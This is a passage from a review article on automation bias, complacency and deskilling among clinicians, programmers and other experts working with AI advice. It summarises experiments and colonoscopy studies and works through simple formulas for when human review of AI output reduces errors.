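With the biased model, clinicians got about 11 more diagnoses wrong in every 100 than they did by themselves. This is much stronger evidence of harm than a gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice. If the researchers had compared the biased model only with the standard one, they would have reported a loss of 14.2 percentage points, but 2.9 of those points came from the standard model improving clinicians' accuracy.

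In the experiment, explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. They were meant to let clinicians see when the model had relied on an irrelevant part of the image, so that they could discount its prediction. But two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so many of them may not have known what to look for.

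### Doctors trained to question the AI

Teaching doctors how AI systems fail is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had already received such training. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

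The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) and conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

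| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model, are larger than the gaps between the two groups' plain averages (11.6 and 14.4 points). Both sets of figures understate the fall on the misleading cases, because three of the six recommendations the second group received were unaltered. If the errors had no effect on those three cases, a fall of 14.4 points across all six means a fall of about 29 points on the three with planted errors.

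The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages for the misled group therefore include doctors who never saw the errors, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no comparison group of untrained doctors who received the same errors.

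### Is the problem AI or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi result shows the effect of wrong information in general. A mistaken referral letter, an outdated textbook or a note from a confident colleague may also lead a doctor to a worse diagnosis. If those sources would have misled doctors just as often, the effect isn't specific to machines, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

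To settle this, researchers could give another group of doctors the same wrong text and tell them a senior physician wrote it. If their scores fell as much as those of doctors who thought it came from ChatGPT, the content of the advice would explain the result. If scores fell further in the ChatGPT group, those doctors would be deferring to the advice because it came from an AI. Scores in that group might also fall less, since some people distrust AI more than they distrust a colleague.

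A fair test would also vary the wording separately from the label. LLMs write fluent, well-organised explanations, while a colleague's note might be two lines long. Doctors could follow ChatGPT more often than a colleague because its text is more persuasive, even if they don't care about the source.

The Qazi trial also needs an unaided group, but for a different reason. Its published comparison doesn't show whether the mixed recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy or had no net effect. Suppose that doctors working alone would have named the right leading diagnosis 76% of the time. The error-free recommendations would then have raised the first group's accuracy to 90.5%, while the mixed recommendations would have left the second group's unchanged because the three good recommendations offset the three bad ones. If unaided doctors would have scored 88%, the mixed recommendations lowered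 the second group's accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

It isn't hard to include a comparison group that works without AI. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 experiment in Japan in which 22 doctors read the same 16 cases, 11 with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses and 11 without it. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight cases. Because both groups read those eight cases, the difficulty of the cases can't explain a difference between the groups.

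*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reaches a similar judgement after reviewing nine main studies, including the mammography experiment and a trial with AI-trained physicians. It classifies the evidence of harm as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it, because the findings come from single studies, simulated reading tasks and trials that lack the necessary comparison.

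If doctors are just as likely to follow a colleague's wrong advice, that weakens the claim that AI is especially misleading, but it doesn't show that human reviewers catch AI's errors. The comparison matters more for choosing a remedy. Hospitals should teach doctors about AI's weaknesses if they trust it too much, but if doctors struggle to question any confident suggestion, they need better ways to check advice from any source.

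### When changing one's mind is right

Doctors' willingness to revise their decisions makes them vulnerable to bad advice but also lets them benefit from good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could revise what they had written.

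Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Much of the gain came from the first question, about how urgently the patient needed care. At first only 12% chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and transfer to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, so most of these patients would have gone to the wrong place if the physicians had kept their first answers.

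Goh and colleagues also found that this benefit was fragile. When they repeated the prompts with the version of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Because the doctors were open to advice, that recommendation could have reinforced their original mistake. The experiment used only one patient's story. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

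In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students, became less accurate for 26 and stayed equally accurate for 94. Students who had done worst beforehand improved most. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that they noticed its influence but couldn't tell whether it was good.

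In Cusacovich's simulated consultations, too, the assistant helped on average despite its errors. Doctors who could see it included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% for doctors who couldn't. Following advice is harmful only when the person would have done better alone.

Some studies find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine experiments that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems they had no stake or expertise in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. The four experiments that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks suited to their work, and the three that found it under similar conditions reported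 much weaker evidence.

Incentives may therefore explain part of the effect, and results from anonymous online workers shouldn't be applied directly to doctors. But counting studies doesn't account for their size, and some that found "no bias" may have been too small to detect it. Lack of expertise also can't explain why the radiologists and hospital clinicians in the larger experiments did so badly when the advice was wrong. They were professionals working on familiar kinds of cases, although no patient depended on their answers.

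### Outside medicine

Researchers find similar behaviour in other safety-critical fields, but its relationship with knowledge isn't simple. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify military aircraft. Participants received suggestions from a human or an AI system and could change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If this pattern holds for professionals, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more trusting without making them better at judging when to trust it. However, the participants were members of the public rather than officers, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly,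 so the results are better evidence of which people rely on AI than of how often a trained crew would accept a wrong target.

Software development allows a more direct test, because researchers can tell whether a program works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a bug that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

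For example, one program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running the example that came with the task could not expose the bug, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have produced a balance of $50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In contrast, they readily identified faulty code when the automatic checks failed and a message described the problem. Nearly all of them did something beyond the compulsory checks, so they weren't simply approving code unread. The 43 failures happened at different stages:

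| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence of the bug | 34 |
| The participant produced evidence but didn't recognise what it meant | 5 |
| The participant recognised the bug but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of these failures were in the observation stage of the OODA loop, because the participants looked at things that did not reveal the mistake. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which added no independent view. The five who misread the evidence failed at the orientation stage.

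Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they succeeded. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent predicted success better. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones took 5.8. A hospital may therefore learn more from looking at what its doctors checked than from asking whether they feel sure about an AI recommendation.

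The result depended heavily on the bug. Participants fixed the one in the billing task 75% of the time but another only 8% of the time, so the 39% doesn't generalise to all code. The experiment measured how often these reviewers caught particular mistakes, which a hospital or software company needs to know if it relies on a reviewer as its safeguard. It doesn't show that the agent made the programs worse, because nobody wrote the same programs without the agent, and people introduce bugs of their own.

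### Why these figures are not a rate for practice

To study how people respond to AI errors, researchers need enough errors to observe. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of real cases, they would need about 600 cases to collect 12 natural errors. Dratsch and colleagues instead made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in 50% of one group's cases. Planting errors is a sensible way to study behaviour, but it makes an experiment's average results depend on the error rate the researchers chose.

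Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *G* the gain in accuracy when it is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong. The average effect of using the AI is then

(1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*.

In Jabbour's experiment, the standard model without explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If we use these figures as rough values for *G* and *L*, the results vary widely with the error rate.

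| Share of cases with wrong advice | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | +2.2 points |
| 20% | About zero |
| 30% | −1.4 points |
| 50% | −4.2 points |

The clinicians behave identically in every row, yet the hospital would report that AI helps its doctors at a 5% error rate and harms them at 50%. Similarly, the 18.3-point fall in the Qazi trial doesn't mean that doctors who use ChatGPT will misdiagnose an extra 18 patients in every 100. The fall on cases with wrong advice is more informative, but it can't simply be multiplied by a system's real error rate, because clinicians might respond differently to rare errors than to common ones.

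Experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong AI advice when errors are rare, if frequent planted errors make participants more careful than they would be at work. Someone who sees a mistake in every third case has much more reason to check the next one than someone who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence of this effect in their programming tasks. Participants fixed a hidden bug in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure.

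Other differences could raise or lower the figure. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a nurse, any of which might reveal the AI's mistake. She also knows that no patient will be injured. One of the programmers said that the tasks felt unimportant and that he or she would check more carefully if the stakes were high. But real clinics have interruptions, queues and tired staff. An editorial published with the Jabbour study warned that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse.

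The results also depend on which errors a study uses. Mistakes planted by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes by itself. A system's own errors tend to occur on difficult or unusual cases, which a doctor may get wrong anyway. A planted error can make an easy case misleading, so following it is more likely to turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used an LLM. Reviewers identified actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%). Of those 115, 67 (58%) had the harmful recommendation in the clinician's final notes, or about 4.6% of all encounters. The reviewers also judged that an existing risk had been fully removed in 118 encounters, some of which may be among the 115.

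The 58% may overstate how often clinicians deferred to the AI. The study had no hidden recommendations like those in Cusacovich's experiment, so nobody knows how many of the 67 clinicians would have written the same thing on their own. A note also doesn't prove that the patient received the treatment or was harmed by it. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events attributed to the AI. Fourteen days is long enough to detect many failed treatments for infections, but not the slow harm that might follow from a missed cancer or an unsuitable long-term drug.

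## Why do trained experts defer to a machine, and does their skill fade?

Experts defer to a machine largely because it is usually right. They pay less attention to it, rarely get to practise spotting its mistakes, and often have better uses for the time checking it would take. It is less clear whether they also lose the ability to work without it. A study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that they might, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

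### Attention moves away from a reliable machine

A doctor with a full ward can't watch everything, so she checks less often on whatever rarely needs her. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that this shift in attention contributes to both complacency and automation bias. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do while monitoring. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness". For example, a doctor who skips a check and sees no harm finds the next one easier to skip.

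In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and AI software can draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall). An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had this software, according to Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The doctors may have been waiting for boxes instead of searching, or they may have been searching more efficiently.

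Sánchez describes a breast screening study in which ten readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The additional misses were omission errors, since the lack of a mark made readers less likely to find a cancer they could often see unaided. However, the readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that particular prompts misdirected them and not that they paid less attention overall. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

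### Rare errors are harder to spot

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI system rarely makes mistakes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in visual search. Volunteers looking for targets in images resembling X-rayed luggage missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People tend to stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

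A reviewer contributes less as the software improves. Suppose one program makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer catches 80, while a better program makes 10 errors and its reviewer catches five. Patients are safer with the better program, because five errors reach them instead of 20. But a hospital that assumed its reviewer still caught 80% of errors would expect only two to get through.

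### Advice seen first frames the case

When the AI's diagnosis comes first, the doctor reasons backward from it. AHRQ describes two habits that make this worse: people scrutinise a suggestion less when it matches what they already suspect, and they find it hard to think of alternatives once they have a plausible answer.

Vaishya and Vaish (2026) argue in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* that this matters most for trainees. An experienced surgeon can test the AI's advice against years of earlier cases, but a trainee may understand the case through the advice. Their article is an editorial with no data of its own, and in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

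The effect may have little to do with machines, as Zwaan and colleagues suspected. In one experiment, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Doctors may also be unaware that the advice has influenced them. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study in which automation bias played a part in nearly half the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

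### Fluent text may sound more certain than it is

An LLM can describe a wrong diagnosis in the same confident tone as a right one. Vaishya and Vaish argue that a coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Research on explanations provides some indirect evidence. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, including 53 on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, explanations made the AI's output easier to interpret or improved accuracy. But 22 found that some formats demanded more mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much (some studies reported both). Most of the explanations were visual or based on similar cases, so the studies don't show how much difference polished prose makes.

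LLM advice may also take longer to check. A doctor can verify a box around a polyp by looking at that spot, but verifying a written diagnosis requires much of the reasoning she would have done without the AI. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped clinicians more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested this explanation.

### When is checking worth the time?

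Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but lose much of that time if clinicians check its output thoroughly. AHRQ notes that people rely on automation more when they are busy. On the invented sepsis ward, examining every flagged patient would take 45 hours. Janhonen and colleagues argue that under such pressure, software sold as decision support can end up making the decision.

Some deference is reasonable even without this pressure. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays on average when

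*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 60% of errors, and avoiding the harm from one error is worth 1,000 minutes of work.

| Chance the output is wrong | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 0.33% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | It breaks even |
| 0.1% | 0.6 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

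A doctor who accepts an output with a 0.1% error rate is therefore not necessarily biased, but she is if she ignores evidence that this particular output is wrong. For example, if the patient looks much too well for someone with sepsis, the chance of an error in his case might be 2% instead of 0.1%. A check would then save 12 minutes on average, so she should check.

But following this reasoning leaves rare errors uncaught. If a hospital processes 100,000 outputs a year with an error rate of 0.1%, about 100 will be wrong. Checking every output would catch about 60 of these errors but take more than 3,300 hours.

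Severe errors can go uncaught for the same reason. If each error did ten times as much harm, so that avoiding one was worth 10,000 minutes, a check would save 6 minutes on average, so it would be worth doing. But people are worse at finding rare errors. If checks caught only 15% of them instead of 60%, the average saving would fall to 1.5 minutes and checking would no longer be worth the time, even though each error would be just as harmful.

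Doctors also can't measure *p* from their own experience, because software that is wrong 1% of the time has a 13% chance of making no errors in the first 200 outputs a doctor sees. The doctor spends time and effort on each check, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error, so the doctor may check less than the patient would want.

### False alarms and rejected advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many false ones. On the sepsis ward, 95 of the 135 alerts are false. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 70% of the time, but she would leave 40 patients with sepsis untreated.

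Real software can be worse than this. Sánchez reports that about 88% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false in the Michigan evaluation, or roughly seven false alarms for every true one. Strong and colleagues found studies in which frequent false alarms gave clinicians more to review and disrupted their work.

An alert with only a 12% chance of being right can still be worth investigating. If an examination detects 60% of sepsis cases and finding one is worth 1,000 minutes, the examination saves 0.12 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 72 minutes on average and takes 20. But the ward doesn't have 45 hours of doctors' time for 135 examinations. When a doctor is short of time, examining one patient means not examining another, so an examination must save more than 20 minutes to be worthwhile.

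The same doctor can trust the software too little when it raises an alert and too much when it doesn't. If 50 patients have sepsis and the software flags 40 of them, a doctor who dismisses half of those alerts and never looks for the other 10 patients leaves 30 untreated.

False alarms also do harm in colonoscopy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that doctors who use polyp-detection software remove about 11–39% more growths that turn out not to be precancerous. Some doctors in the study by Pedersen and colleagues found the software's sound signal disturbing, and the researchers note that false markings can be tiring.

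Experienced doctors in that study found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, but they may also have been finding most of the relevant polyps already. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't record how often doctors ignored a correct marking.

Doctors may also reject good advice from LLMs. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely improved their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did much better on the same cases by itself. According to Sánchez, the researchers thought some physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this.

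### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of fading skill in 1983, in a paper about automated industrial plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable.
2. They keep an operator for the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails.
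3. The operator no longer does the routine work, so he gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the process.
4. When he has to take over, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so he needs more skill than before but has less.

She also concluded that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors won't have that experience. She added that the more reliable the automation is, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

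Vaishya and Vaish note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills.

Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who needs his skill mainly in emergencies, a clinician who reviews AI output needs hers every day, because she uses the same knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. If her skill fades, her checks are less likely to find an error (*d* falls). With a 1% error rate and the other figures above, if *d* fell from 60% to 15%, a two-minute check would save 1.5 minutes instead of 6. Checking would then take more time than it saved, and if she stopped doing it, she would lose more practice.

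### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in patients at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. Because the software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, they could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when staff were getting used to the software.

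The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
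| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they started using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

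These figures would also appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so busier doctors may have hurried. The study had no comparison centre without AI.

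Chance may also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. Unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average even if nothing else changes, an effect called regression to the mean.

Doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a real decline.

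Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI, which is closer to complacency than to lost skill. The difference matters because attention could recover quickly once the software was gone, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

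van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, propose "skill reallocation" instead. They argue that doctors may have spent less effort on spotting polyps and more on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This might be harmless while the AI is on, but patients examined without it would still lose out. The Polish study didn't measure the things that should have improved. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their work as generating a hypothesis, not as proof.

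### What other colonoscopy studies found

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
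| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors appeared to keep some of their improvement mostly because of who performed the later examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and two of those three had the group's lowest detection rates. The improvement almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors.

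This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so they could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

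A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas got better, while those who found fewer stayed the same. However, the study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. Doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

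### Trainees who never acquire the skill

A trainee who uses AI from the start might never learn to work without it. Vaishya and Vaish describe a junior surgeon planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, he would interpret the scans, propose a plan and defend it to a senior colleague. If software gives him the classification and the plan, he may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they generate it themselves than when they read it. AHRQ calls this the generation effect. A doctor who lets software write her notes may therefore remember less about her patients.

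Levartovsky and Kopylov, who also wrote a letter about the Polish study, worry that colonoscopy trainees will learn to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps. But software that points out polyps the trainees miss could also teach them what to look for.

The limited evidence on colonoscopy trainees favours the software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors, some trained with AI and the others conventionally, and report that AI training improved the quality of later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in ability could easily have produced this result. The inexperienced doctors in Norway are less informative about beginners because each had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

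Learning to spot polyps also differs from learning to diagnose. A box on the screen points a trainee to a possible polyp that he can see for himself, whereas an LLM's diagnosis may replace the reasoning he was supposed to practise. Sánchez found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, so there is almost no evidence on whether diagnostic reasoning fades or fails to develop. To find out, researchers would have to follow trainees for years and test them without AI. This will become harder as hospitals give every trainee the same software, leaving nobody to compare them with.

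## Does a human with AI decide better than either alone?

In most experiments, people decide better with AI than without it. But when the AI alone decides better than the person alone, the pair usually does worse than the AI by itself. Whether reviewers reduce errors depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well they can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

### The "fundamental theorem" of informatics

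In 2009, the researcher Charles Friedman proposed that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person working without it. He called this a "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, the study of how medicine can use information and computers. It is a goal for designers rather than a mathematical result, and a badly designed program can fail to meet it.

People often quote a stronger version of the theorem. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, states it as the claim that human and computer together will outperform either alone, and argues that recent results contradict this version.

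Friedman's claim can be true even when the stronger one is false. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of patients correctly by herself, the software diagnoses 90%, and the doctor using the software diagnoses 80%. She does better with the software than without it, but worse than the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it "augmentation" when the pair does better than the human alone and "synergy" when it does better than either alone.

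The evidence mainly counts against synergy, where a human with AI does better than either alone. Augmentation, where a human does better with AI than without it, holds on average, although experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can make doctors' decisions worse than no advice would. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital needs to know whether AI improves the doctor's decisions, but if it is choosing whether to keep a reviewer at all, it has to compare the pair with the AI alone.

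### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and a doctor reviews every answer. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the probability that the doctor corrects a wrong answer, and *w* the probability that she reverses a right one.

An error can reach the patient in two ways. Either the AI is wrong and she lets it through, which happens in *e*(1 − *c*) of cases, or the AI is right and she overrules it, which happens in (1 − *e*)*w* of cases. The final error rate is therefore

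*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, the error rate without her. That requires *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, which is the same as

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

For example, a doctor might correct half of a program's wrong answers (*c* = 50%) and reverse 2% of its right ones (*w* = 2%). The table shows how her changes would affect 1,000 answers from a mediocre program and 1,000 from a better one.

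| Per 1,000 answers | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers she reverses | 18 | About 20 |
| Errors after review | 68 | About 30 |

The reviewer lowers the mediocre program's error rate from 10% to 6.8% but raises the better program's from 2% to about 3%. She is 25 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, so she introduces more errors than she corrects once right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 25 to 1. This happens when a program's error rate is below 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Patients are still safer with the better program, even with her reviewing it, than with the mediocre program and her review.

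The break-even point is sensitive to both of her abilities:

| Wrong answers corrected (*c*) | Right answers reversed (*w*) | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

These abilities probably change as the software improves. People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which lowers *c* and raises the break-even point. But a doctor who trusts the software more may override fewer right answers, which lowers the break-even point. A hospital can't tell from the override rate which effect is larger, because the rate counts good and bad overrides together.

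What the reviewer knows about the AI also matters. In *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, Price (2024) describes work by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians received explanations of a model's recommendations. Physicians given a little accurate information did worse than the model alone, those given a lot did better, and those given a lot of only somewhat accurate information did worse again. Price also warns that designers tend to imagine a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time. A hospital that measures *c* with rested specialists will overestimate how many errors a tired junior doctor catches.

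The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, in which overruling a wrong answer always produces the right one. With ten possible diagnoses, a doctor can replace one wrong answer with another, so *c* should count only the overrides that produce the right answer.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the software raises 40 true alerts for sepsis and 95 false ones, and misses 10 patients who have it. Suppose a doctor reviews only the alerts and dismisses 60 of the false ones and 4 of the true ones. The total number of errors falls from 105 to 49, but the number of missed sepsis patients rises from 10 to 14.

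But her review does more harm than good if missing a septic patient is 19 times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily, the ratio used earlier to set a treatment threshold. She prevents 60 units of harm by dismissing false alerts and causes 4 × 19 = 76 by dismissing true ones.

She could instead accept every alert and check the 865 patients without one. If she finds 3 of the 10 missed patients and wrongly treats 17 others, she adds 14 errors overall. But she prevents 3 × 19 = 57 units of harm and causes 17.

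| What the doctor reviews | Septic patients missed | Treated unnecessarily | Total errors | Harm if a miss counts 19 times | Harm if a miss counts 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 95 | 105 | 285 | 135 |
| Alerts only | 14 | 35 | 49 | 301 | 91 |
| Patients without alerts only | 7 | 112 | 119 | 245 | 140 |
| Everyone | 11 | 52 | 63 | 261 | 96 |

If a miss is only four times as harmful, perhaps because the antibiotic is dangerous for these patients, the conclusions reverse, so that reviewing the alerts helps and checking the other patients does slightly more harm than good.

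In general, let *K* be the harm of a missed case divided by the harm of an unnecessary treatment. Review helps if

*K* × (missed cases found − true alerts dismissed) + (false alerts dismissed − unnecessary treatments added) > 0.

A hospital therefore has to decide how bad a missed case is before it can judge whether its reviewers are helping. Most experiments on human–AI teams report accuracy or a similar score, which doesn't settle how bad a missed case is.

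### An LLM that outscored the doctors using it

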